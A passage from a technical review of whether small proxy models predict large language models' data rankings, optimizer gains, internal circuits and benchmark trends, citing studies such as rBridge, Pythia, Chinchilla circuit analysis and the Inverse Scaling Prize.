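Koh and colleagues developed a measure called rBridge for reasoning tasks that small models cannot do. A small model that cannot solve a problem may still find a good solution more or less surprising, depending on its training data. The method has three steps:

1. A much stronger model writes out its reasoning for each problem.
2. The small model reads this reasoning, and the researchers record its loss on each token.
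3. They give more weight to tokens that the stronger model was confident about, so that steps in the argument count for more than formatting or phrasing.

The written-out reasoning also suits small models better than a benchmark's own reference answers, because it is more like their pretraining text. Using it lowered the models' loss by an average of 75% across five benchmarks.

On the DataDecide datasets, rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% using models with fewer than 100 million parameters. Other measures needed between 100 and 733 times as much compute to do equally well. This result covers only two multiple-choice tests, ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA. Koh and colleagues left out the mathematics benchmarks because even the 1.2-billion-parameter target model's scores on them were too noisy.

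A separate rBridge experiment used larger target models, with 13 and 32 billion parameters. The small model's rBridge score tracked the large model's accuracy as the amount of training data from a single source varied. This shows that the score can follow a model's progress, but doesn't show that it can choose between datasets. In another test, a relationship fitted on one dataset gave accurate predictions for a second dataset at 7 billion parameters.

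Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also have small models read worked solutions, but their method needs only the text, not the stronger model's confidence. They combined ten statistics with eight ways of weighting tokens to get 80 measures. The best measure for ranking datasets was how often the solution's next token was among the small model's top five guesses, with extra weight on common tokens. It had a decision accuracy above 85% using about 1/100,000 of the target's compute. Ranking by benchmark accuracy took more than a tenth of the target's compute to match that.

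The 85% is probably somewhat optimistic, because Patel and colleagues picked the best of 80 measures after seeing how each performed on these datasets. Their experiment ranking 18 finished reasoning models suggests how much this can matter. The best single measure correlated at 0.62 with the true ranking when they chose it using all the test scores, but at 0.54 when they chose it on other tasks. The reduction in compute also looks largest when raw accuracy is the baseline. Magnusson and colleagues had already exceeded 80% on several benchmarks with 0.01% of the target's compute by using the probability of the correct answer.

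All of these measures succeeded on the same 25 datasets and 1-billion-parameter models, so their successes are not independent evidence that small models can rank data.

### A slight change in learning rate

Wang and colleagues make the more basic objection that DataDecide used the same hyperparameters to train on every dataset. Engineers would tune a large model to suit its data, and a slightly higher learning rate was enough to reverse the ranking of two versions of the DCLM dataset.

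Their explanation starts from a single training step. The step changes the parameters by the learning rate η times the gradient of the training loss, in the direction that lowers the loss. A second-order Taylor expansion gives the approximate change in the loss on a separate validation text:

Δℓ_val ≈ −η a + (η²/2) b

Here a = ∇ℓ_val · ∇ℓ measures alignment, or how closely the direction that lowers the loss on the training text matches the direction that lowers it on the validation text. The second term, b = ∇ℓᵀH∇ℓ, measures how the validation loss curves along the training direction, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss. When b is positive, a longer step lowers the validation loss by less than alignment alone would, and may overshoot.

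Suppose dataset A has a = 2 and b = 10, while dataset B has a = 1.8 and b = 4. (The numbers are invented.)

| Learning rate | Change in loss, dataset A | Change in loss, dataset B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0195 | −0.0178 | A |
| 0.10 | −0.150 | −0.160 | B |

At the low rate, the squared term is tiny, so A does better because its alignment is higher. At the high rate, A's greater curvature outweighs that advantage. The order changes at η = 2(2 − 1.8)/(10 − 4), or about 0.067.

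Wang and colleagues suggest training proxy models with a very low learning rate, 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 datasets, with target models of up to 1 billion parameters that they tuned separately for each dataset. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

Rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. With standard learning rates, the correlation between the rankings from small models and tuned large models was below 0.75. With a very low learning rate, it was above 0.95 between a 125-million-parameter proxy and a 1-billion-parameter target. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, these correlations correspond to decision accuracies of about 78% and 90%.

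The paper gives the rate behind the 0.95 result as 10⁻⁵ in the introduction and 10⁻⁶ in a figure caption. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, because the researchers recommend any rate between the two, and three kinds of proxy model had correlations above 0.92 at rates below 10⁻⁴.

The one-step calculation explains why rankings are more stable at low learning rates, but not why they should match the rankings of well-tuned models. Wang and colleagues support that claim with experiments and with a proof for random feature models, a simple kind of network in which only the last layer learns. The proof shows that if such a network is wide enough and the learning rate low enough, two datasets will probably rank in the same order as they would with an infinitely wide network. Real language models are much more complicated, so the experiments are the stronger evidence, though they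 cover only models trained on each text once.

### Easy and difficult comparisons

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) found more encouraging results for ordinary small-model experiments in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained models on ten datasets and compared their losses on six test sets. The losses of 57-million-parameter models generally tracked those of 760-million-parameter models closely, though the smaller models used 175 times less compute. For 40-million-parameter models, the relationship was weaker only on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests. On two other tests, small models' losses tracked those of the large models even when the small models' answers were no better than guesses.

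The choice of datasets may explain much of the difference from Wang and colleagues' results. Six of the ten datasets came from single sources, such as Wikipedia. A model trained on Wikipedia will differ from one trained on ordinary web pages at almost any size, and a few large differences like this can produce a high correlation even if similar datasets swap ranks. Several of Wang and colleagues' 23 datasets differed only in how strictly they were deduplicated or filtered.

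A second experiment by Khaddaj and colleagues supports this reading. They used proxy models to estimate how useful individual training examples would be, then trained a 760-million-parameter model on the best ones. The selected data always beat a random selection, but the advantage began to shrink once the proxy used only about a quarter of the large model's compute. Picking the best examples from a single collection requires finer distinctions than comparing ten different datasets, and the small models became unreliable at it at a much smaller gap in compute.

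### A ranking that reverses as models grow

Better tuning and measurement cannot fix every reversal. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) studies how many times to repeat a small amount of valuable text. The specialised text totalled 100 million tokens and always made up 80% of the training data, with general web text making up the rest, so more repetition also meant a longer run.

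On Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical and scientific text, a 50-million-parameter model reached a lower loss with 16 passes over the data than with 8. At 80 million parameters, the loss was 0.10 nats lower with 8 passes. At 520 million, it was 0.52 nats lower with 8 passes, which used half as many training tokens, and a repeat with six new seeds found a difference of 0.51. Eight passes gave a lower loss in all twelve comparisons at that size, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

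The paper models this as two competing effects. More training lowers the loss, but repeating the same text eventually raises the loss on new text, and this second effect grows faster with model size.

They also show exactly when such a ranking reverses. Suppose 16 passes beat 8 by a margin m in the small model. Let δ(r) be the change in loss, for r passes, on moving from the small model to the large one. Then 8 passes will win in the large model if

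δ(16) − δ(8) > m

Running more seeds on the small model gives a better estimate of m but no information about δ.

Results from several small sizes can help identify the best option at a larger size. For medical papers and for legal cases, Wang and Kanamori tested seven numbers of passes on models of 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, fitted a trend for each number, and shortlisted three. At 520 million parameters, both shortlists contained the best of the seven. Reusing the best number from 80 million parameters would have raised the loss by 0.85 nats on the medical text and 2.49 on the legal text, both large increases.

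A shortlist of the three best options at 80 million parameters also did worse, by 0.21 and 0.66 nats. Here, unlike in DataDecide, the trend across sizes added information that a ranking at one size could not. This is probably because the best number of passes keeps falling as models grow, while most datasets in DataDecide kept roughly the same order.

### Faster optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's parameters. Most developers have used AdamW, and many researchers have claimed that new optimizers beat it. They usually express the gain as a speedup, which is 1.4 if AdamW needs 1.4 times as much training data as the new optimizer to reach the same loss.

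Many new optimizers are claimed to train models about twice as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the learning rate of a commonly used AdamW baseline made training about twice as fast for a 100-million-parameter model. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double the speed of training just because its inventors had tuned it and not AdamW.

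Using the same settings for both would also be unfair, because optimizers need different ones. The best weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for the Lion optimizer. Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned 11 optimizers separately, and none had a speedup above 1.4x. They also advise against comparing unfinished runs, because the optimizers' ranking can change as the learning rate falls towards the end of training.

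Even after accounting for poor tuning, the best optimizers, such as Muon and SOAP, beat AdamW, but their advantage shrank as the models grew, from a factor of up to 1.4 in the smallest models to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. A scaling law fitted to these runs predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, think that is another tuning problem, this time in the large models, rather than a real effect of scale. They tuned each optimizer at 190 million parameters and adjusted the settings for larger models using maximal update parametrization and a rule that lowers weight decay as the network gets wider. Muon, SOAP and a third optimizer, Shampoo, then kept a speedup of about 1.4 in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.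 When the researchers left the settings unchanged, the advantage quickly disappeared. When they adjusted Muon by a rule designed for AdamW, its speedup was below 1.1 in the largest model.

Large models may be less sensitive to imperfect settings, as Lourie and colleagues found, but small differences in loss change speedups a lot. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in compute. A slightly wrong learning rate in the large model can therefore eliminate the entire speedup.

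The disagreement is unresolved. Wen, Hall and colleagues also adjusted their settings for the largest models, using formulas fitted to smaller ones. A full search for AdamW showed that its formula worked well, but the formula for Muon may have been less accurate. The two teams also used different data and batch sizes (the amount of text processed in each step), which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge makes the results hard to reconcile. The October 2026 version of the first study still reports a decline to 1.1.

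A third comparison ranks different optimizers highest. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained about 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters. At the largest size, AdEMAMix and MARS outperformed Muon. Wen, Hall and colleagues think this is partly because Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning with much smaller batches, which favour optimizers that average out noise. Semenov and colleagues also used lower learning rates in the larger models.

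Semenov and colleagues found that the ranking of optimizers changed even at a fixed model size. At 124 million parameters, MARS and Lion did poorly with small batches but improved greatly when the batches were eight times larger. In the shortest small-batch runs, a version of Muon was best, but AdEMAMix overtook it when training lasted longer. Large models normally train with bigger batches and for longer than their proxies, so if an optimizer loses its advantage in a large model, the number of parameters may not be the cause.

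### What this means for the three views

These studies give considerable support to Lourie and colleagues' case for well-tuned small models. Several failures that seemed to result from using small models came from a bad learning rate, an uninformative benchmark or a weak baseline. But tuning the small model is not always enough, because the optimizer results also depend on how engineers adjust the settings for the large one. For choosing datasets, fitted curves have so far done no better than a simple ranking.

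The ranking in the repetition experiments reversed as the models grew, which supports the view that only experiments at the target scale can show which option is best. Still, a decision accuracy of 80% is far better than guessing, and keeping a shortlist is safer than picking a single winner. Wang and colleagues found that choosing only the top few datasets from proxies with standard learning rates could raise the large model's loss by more than 0.25, while proxies with very low learning rates kept the increase small.

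On the third view, the 80% figure should be reported with its conditions, which are 25 English-language web-based datasets, ten multiple-choice tests, one ratio of tokens to parameters, fixed rules for setting hyperparameters, and a target size of 1 billion parameters.

The size of the target is the most important of these limits. Apart from the seven fine-tuning selections, the largest models in nearly all these rankings have between 0.5 and 1.4 billion parameters. Companies use proxy models of about that size to make decisions about much larger ones. Going from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters multiplies compute by 8,100. Some of the proxies in these studies predicted across a bigger gap, since a 4-million-parameter model uses about 60,000 times less compute than a 1-billion-parameter one. Nobody knows whether the ratio between proxy and target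 size matters more than the size of the target.

Testing whether the rankings hold at 90 billion parameters would mean training a model of that size on each of the 25 datasets. With one run per dataset and 100 tokens per parameter, this would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs in total, roughly three times the compute used to train Meta's largest Llama 3 model.

The team that wants to know whether mathematical text improves reasoning has even less evidence. None of the measures Magnusson and colleagues tried could predict accuracy on mathematics problems, and Koh and colleagues left mathematics out of their dataset rankings. A 1-billion-parameter target model solves too few of these problems to give a reliable ranking, so the team would need larger target models to find out whether its small models can be trusted.

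## Do mechanisms found in small models appear in large ones?

A team that knows how a 1-billion-parameter model solves a problem may want to assume that its 90-billion-parameter model solves it the same way. This is a stronger assumption than expecting both models to rank datasets the same way, because two models can do best on the same data and still work differently inside. Studying only the small model could also save a lot of effort. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most researchers who trace circuits directly do so in models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, because the methods take a lot of compute and become less reliable as models grow.

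### A family of models trained alike

To find out whether a mechanism depends on model size, researchers need models that differ in little else. *Pythia* (2023) describes a family of open models built for such comparisons, with the same basic architecture and the same training text in the same order. The family now has ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps, and the developers saved 154 checkpoints of each, closely spaced at first and then one every 1,000 steps. If a component appears at step 1,000 in one model and at step 5,000 in another, the text cannot explain the difference, because both models have trained on the same text at any given step.

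Pythia had only one run per size until van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added nine more at each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size usually had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but they agreed only moderately on individual answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical answers. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers whose training loss had suddenly spiked, so a researcher with a single run of that size could have studied an outlier without knowing it.

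Even in this family, depth, width and number of attention heads all change with size. The 160-million-parameter model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model has 32 layers with 32 heads each. The amount of training text stays fixed, so the smallest model is trained on about 21,000 tokens per parameter and the largest on only 25. Each new seed in PolyPythias changes both the starting parameters and the order of the text, so researchers cannot tell from the suite which of the two caused a difference between runs.

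Pythia also cannot show what happens in other architectures, after reinforcement learning or other later training, or in models much larger than 12 billion parameters. The suite has only one run per size above 410 million parameters, so a difference between two of those sizes could be due to chance.

### What "the same mechanism" can mean

Attention heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so if head 1 in layer 3 of a small model performs some job, there is no reason to expect head 1 in layer 3 of another model to do the same job, even if the two models differ only in their random seed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways in which mechanisms in two models can correspond. Induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, correspond in four of these ways.

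| Axis | Two models match if their components | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | do the same job, wherever they are | Appear in models of many sizes |
| Development | appear at a similar point in training | Follow similar paths during training |
| Position | are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | Tend to form at similar relative depths |
| Relations | interact with other components in the same way | Rely on an earlier head that marks the previous token |
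| Configuration | occupy the same region of the weights or activations | No claim |

A mechanism in a small model can match one in a large model in function (what the model does), algorithm (the steps it takes) or components (the particular heads and layers that carry out those steps). Trott considers function the only strictly necessary match, but two models can produce the same answer by different steps.

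*Weak universality* is the idea that different models learn the same algorithms but encode them differently. Under strong universality, the encodings would match too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that if only weak universality holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not apply to others.

### Heads that look back one token

Trott tested development and position on a very simple component, an attention head that looks at the token just before the current one. The models were nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Trott ran each model on ten English stories at 16 points in training, using a laptop, and scored every head by the average share of its attention that went to the previous token:

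R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

Here A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j in a sentence of n tokens. A head that always attends only to the previous token scores 1.

In all four sizes, strong previous-token heads appeared at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve was fitted to the highest-scoring head in every run, and it explained 95% of the variation using only the training step. The original Pythia models were all trained on the same text at the same step, so they could not be used to test whether a particular stretch of text triggers these heads. The new seeds shuffle the text, and the heads still appear at about the same time.

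The heads' location was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Across sizes, they showed only a slight tendency to form in the middle layers.

Larger models developed the heads somewhat earlier and more steeply, and their best heads scored higher. This trend may not continue at larger scales. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked how quickly Pythia models learned a task about names. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter one. Learning a whole task is different from developing a single kind of head, but a trend measured up to 410 million parameters is weak evidence about models 30 times that size.

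Trott measured only where the heads attend. To show that they do the same job in every model, someone would have to remove them and see which predictions get worse.

### One algorithm, changing heads

Tigges and colleagues traced whole circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In their main task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". To find a circuit, they left some of the model's connections intact and fed the rest activations from a sentence in which Mary gives the drink. The circuit is the smallest set of intact connections that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance.

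They worked out the algorithm in the 160-million-parameter model, where it has three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. Other heads use this information to turn attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the end of the sentence, while copy-suppression heads make the repeated name less likely.

The researchers then measured how much each step contributed in models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each step, they divided the effect of removing its heads by the effect of removing everything that could have performed that step. The ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. It stayed fairly stable from when the circuit formed until the end of training.

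Individual heads were much less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began acting as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. The main head for continuing sequences, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost that behaviour late in training, as a head six layers higher became better at it. The model's performance hardly changed.

The algorithm also varied in its details. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model lacked one kind of head for detecting repeated names that the larger models had. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. Copy-suppression heads suppress the wrong name in Pythia, but in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model about the same size as the smaller Pythia, they suppress the correct name and make the model worse at the task. A researcher who assumed that these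 heads had the same effect in both models would be wrong about whether they help or hurt performance.

This is good evidence that one algorithm recurs across an 18-fold range of model sizes, but the researchers examined it in this detail for only one task. They chose all four tasks because even small models can do them, so the study could not have found a mechanism that exists only in large models. They also expect harder tasks, which allow more solutions, may show less agreement.

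Attention heads differ even between models of the same size. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 kinds of small transformer, most of them 50 times with different starting parameters. They matched each head to the head in the same layer of another run whose attention pattern was most similar. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity between matched heads was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. The drop in the middle layers was larger in deeper models.

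The training recipe also affects how consistent attention heads are between runs. AdamW, which keeps weights small, made heads in deeper models considerably more consistent without making predictions worse. The largest model in the study had 124 million parameters, so we can't use its figures for large models. But a head with no close match in a second run of the same small model is a poor guide to a model a hundred times larger.

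### A mechanism that smaller models lacked

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether circuit analysis works on a large model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it gets from identifying the right answer to printing the corresponding letter.

Researchers could not have studied this multiple-choice circuit in Chinchilla's smaller relatives, because those models could not do the task. On MMLU, which has four options per question, the 1-billion-parameter model chose the correct letter 25% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter model 26%, which is about chance. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68%. The two smaller models also did no better than guessing on a made-up task that needed no knowledge, only the ability to pick the option containing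 a given word. A search for the circuit at 7 billion parameters would have found nothing, which is the kind of missed effect that supporters of the strict view worry about.

Size alone may not explain why the ability to answer multiple-choice questions appeared late. Lieberum and colleagues suspect the reason is that such questions are rare in the training data, not that the task is inherently hard. Shao and colleagues have since traced multiple-choice circuits in models with as few as 500 million parameters, which suggests that different training can give much smaller models the ability.

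Existing tools worked on Chinchilla. Researchers calculated how much each of its 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers directly raised the score of the correct letter on multiple-choice questions. They found that 45 of these components accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. To test this finding, they ran the model on one question and replaced the outputs of all 45 components with their outputs on another question. The model then mostly gave the letter that was correct for the other question.

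The most interesting of these were the "correct letter" heads. Other heads gather information about the right answer from its text, and the correct letter heads use that information to find and copy the matching letter. Lieberum and colleagues could compress the part of each head that locates the letter into three dimensions with no loss of performance on normal questions. They guessed that these dimensions represent an item's place in a list, such as "third option".

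That explanation was only partly right. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss that they should have. The heads seem to use both general information about list position and something specific to the usual letters. So the methods developed on small models could identify important components in a model with 70 billion parameters, but they only partly explained what those components do.

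### Attention design and size

Small and large models often differ in design as well as size. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that how concentrated a circuit is depends more on the design of the attention layers than on the number of parameters.

An attention head computes a query for the current token and compares it with a key for each token up to that point. It then copies information, called values, from the tokens whose keys match best. Every head in Pythia has its own keys and values, but in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, groups of six or seven heads share one set to save memory. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, most important first, and counted how many removals it took to reduce a model's performance by 80%.

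| Model | Name task | Copying random sequences | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 5 | Cannot do it | 135 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

These results use only facts that every model in a family can recall. When Venkatesh instead tested each model on every fact it could recall, the number of removals needed for the largest Pythia fell from 93 to 4, so the count also depends on the choice of facts.

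In Qwen2.5, the way models recall facts changes abruptly between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Removing all the heads in the first layer lowers accuracy by 36% in the smallest model, but by 97% at 1.5 billion and 93% at 7 billion. The most important head for recalling facts moves from the fifth layer to the first. (The paper's text gives eight as the number of removals the smallest model needs, while its table lists one, but this discrepancy does not affect the first-layer results.) A researcher who mapped this circuit only at 0.5 billion parameters would look in the wrong place in the larger models.

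There are several reasons to be cautious about this explanation. Qwen2.5 and Pythia also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and Venkatesh acknowledges that only matched models trained with and without shared keys and values could isolate the effect of sharing them. Removing one set of shared values disrupts every head that uses it, so a single removal in Qwen2.5 can do as much damage as six or seven removals in Pythia. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the first layer is the bottleneck for both names and facts. That layer may do basic processing that every task needs, in which case removing it would ruin factual recall even if the model recalls facts elsewhere.

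The evidence for an abrupt change also comes from three models, each trained once. Telling a sharp threshold from a gradual shift or an unusual run would require training models at several sizes between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with several seeds at each size.

Even so, the comparison is a reason for caution about Pythia, which is the most convenient family for studying the effect of size but does not share keys and values as many newer models do. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) also found that circuits differ between architectures at about 1 billion parameters. If they still differ at 70 billion, a circuit map of one company's model would not apply to another's. The paper suggests looking for regularities within a class of models, such as a tendency to build more complex circuits on top of previous-token heads. The timing of circuit formation looks more general,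 since induction and previous-token heads formed within the first 2% of training in all three models the paper discusses.

### Carrying features from one model to another

Researchers can also describe a model by its features, the properties of the text that it tracks, such as whether a passage is in French. They often treat a feature as a direction in the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer adds to. Bali and colleagues found the residual stream much more consistent between runs than the attention heads. They used a different similarity measure for each, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

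Two models can have the same features but store them along different directions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that the features of models trained from different seeds match once researchers rotate one model's activations to align with the other's. If so, tools based on activations should carry over between models better than tools based on particular weights or components.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tried this across sizes. They ran the same text through a small and a large model from one family and fitted a linear map between their activations:

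h_large ≈ h_small P + b

P is a matrix and b is a list of constants. The model pairs were Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters, two sizes of GPT-2, and Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The map was used to transfer three tools.

Of these, the sparse autoencoder takes the most compute to train. It is a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. Starting from the small Pythia model's autoencoder, the researchers trained one for the larger model with 30% to 50% less compute than training from scratch, including the compute used to fit the map. This saving assumes the small autoencoder already exists. Without further training, the transferred autoencoder was much worse than one made for the larger model, and in the Gemma pair it left up to 42% of the variation in the activations unexplained.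 One reason is that the smaller Gemma model represents each token with 2,304 numbers and the larger one with 3,584, so features carried over from the small model can cover only part of the larger space.

Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from the activations, transferred well on most of eight test datasets. Steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to the activations to change what a model writes, had mixed results. Vectors from one Gemma model could make the other answer in a different language, but they worked poorly for some languages and tended to work better for common ones. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

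Chen and colleagues also compared different kinds of features in the GPT-2 pair. Structural features, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features tied to meaning, such as food or animals, tended to transfer either well or badly. The researchers suggest that larger models may use much of their extra capacity for more specific meanings. If so, a small model would be a good guide to how a large one handles grammar, but not to the specialised concepts that only the large one has.

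Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, had more consistent success steering the same Gemma pair. On most of their multiple-choice tasks, vectors carried over from the 2-billion-parameter model shifted the larger model's answers much as vectors derived from the larger model itself did. Their method needs two models with the same tokenizer and similar training data. They do not know whether it would work between models of 100 million and 70 billion parameters, and they mention another team that got mixed or negative results with linear maps.

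These maps reduce the resources needed to study a large model that already exists. They cannot predict the features of a large model before it has been trained, because fitting them requires that model's activations.

### Which level of description carries over best

Shao and colleagues made the most direct attempt to transfer a circuit between models, component by component. They scored the importance of each attention head and MLP layer in a small model, then learned a matrix that maps these scores to predicted scores for a larger model. To test a prediction, they left the top-ranked components intact, disrupted the rest, and measured how much of its performance the larger model kept, averaging over circuits of different sizes.

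The table below gives their results for multiple-choice questions. The last column shows what share of the possible improvement over a random mapping the transferred circuit achieved.

| Small model → large model | Random mapping | Transferred circuit | Circuit found directly | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 → 3 billion | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1 → 8 billion | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
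| Llama 3, 3 → 8 billion | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 → 1.5 billion | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 → 3 billion | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 → 3 billion | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

Shao and colleagues report higher recovery figures, such as 50% for the transfer from 1 to 8 billion parameters, because they divide the transferred score by the direct one without first subtracting the random score. Transfer looks successful at 3 billion parameters partly because the direct method, which it is measured against, also did poorly there. The test set for this task had only 50 questions, so small differences in score mean little.

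The method also relies on the large model, because the researchers used its outputs to train the matrix. When they skipped this training on the Llama 3 pair with 1 and 3 billion parameters and instead matched layers by relative depth, the result was no better than a random mapping on any of the six tasks. A component's location in a small model is therefore of very little help in finding it in a large one.

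Components therefore carry over least well from small models to large ones. The evidence against relying on them is also the broadest, since it covers changes between random seeds, during training and between model sizes.

Function carries over most widely from small models to large ones. The Pythia models above 1 billion parameters and all three Qwen2.5 models can continue a repeated sequence, although their circuits look very different. But researchers learn little from this, because they can see that a large model can do a task without looking inside it. Function is also an unreliable guide to what a small model lacks, as Chinchilla shows.

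The algorithm is the most useful level of description to carry over from a small model, because a researcher can use it to decide what to look for in a larger one. The best evidence that the algorithm carries over comes from a single task in one family of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. A researcher with a 90-billion-parameter model could reasonably start from the three steps of the name task, search for heads that carry them out, and test whether removing those heads has the expected effect, but could not reasonably assume that it will.

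Even if automated tools could find circuits in any new model, which might remove the need to start from a small one, Trott argues that researchers would still need a way to describe how the circuits in different models resemble each other. For now, the tools also work less well on larger models. Shao and colleagues think their transferred circuits sometimes outperform the directly traced ones because tracing gives cleaner results in small models.

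## Do benchmark trends and behaviours continue at larger scale?

Benchmark scores are much easier to compare across model sizes than circuits are, and on most benchmarks they rise as models grow. In 2022 the organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that they received 99 entries and awarded 11 third prizes. No entry won a higher prize because none showed convincingly enough that the failure would matter in practice.

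The winning tasks are easy for people, who agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time. In Resisting Correction, the model has to repeat a sentence that contains a mistake. In Memo Trap, it has to end a famous quotation with a different word. NeQA adds "not" to ordinary multiple-choice questions, and Redefine gives a familiar symbol a new meaning, such as π = 462. The organisers tested the entries on models from several companies, including private ones that entrants could not access, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of one model family.

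McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes. Larger models may rely more on memorised text, imitate common human errors more closely, do an easier task that resembles the intended one, or pick up a misleading pattern in the examples they are given.

### A trend that turned around

In Hindsight Neglect, another of the winning tasks, the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. For example, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5. The correct answer is that he should not have played, because the bet loses $46.70 on average. Before this question, the prompt gives ten examples with correct answers, but in all of them the good bets happen to win and the bad bets happen to lose. A model can therefore reproduce all ten answers by checking only whether the person won.

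Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the contest's tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. These are the percentages of correct answers on five of the tasks, where guessing would score about 50%:

| Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
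| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |

On Hindsight Neglect, the smallest model scores close to chance, and the 8-billion-parameter model scores far below it. A model that simply failed to understand the question would not do that badly, so the 8-billion-parameter model seems to have learned to judge a bet by its outcome. The largest model mostly judges the bet by its odds. Wei and colleagues call judging by outcome a distractor task. They suggest that medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, while large models can ignore it and do the real one, but they describe this explanation as speculative and did not test it.

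In PaLM, scores on six of the eleven tasks fell and then rose as the models got larger (a U-shaped trend). Four tasks still got worse with size, and one improved throughout. The smallest model was trained on 40 billion tokens instead of the 780 billion used for the others, so the first step in each row reflects a difference in training data as well as in the number of parameters.

The contest's organisers replied that a model's scores can follow a U-shaped curve without the model having solved the task. On Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, the largest PaLM model still scored below the smallest. The NeQA gap is only 3.7 points on 300 questions, which could easily be chance, but the gaps on the other two tasks are about 10 and 14 points on much larger test sets. Wei and colleagues make a similar point about their own results.

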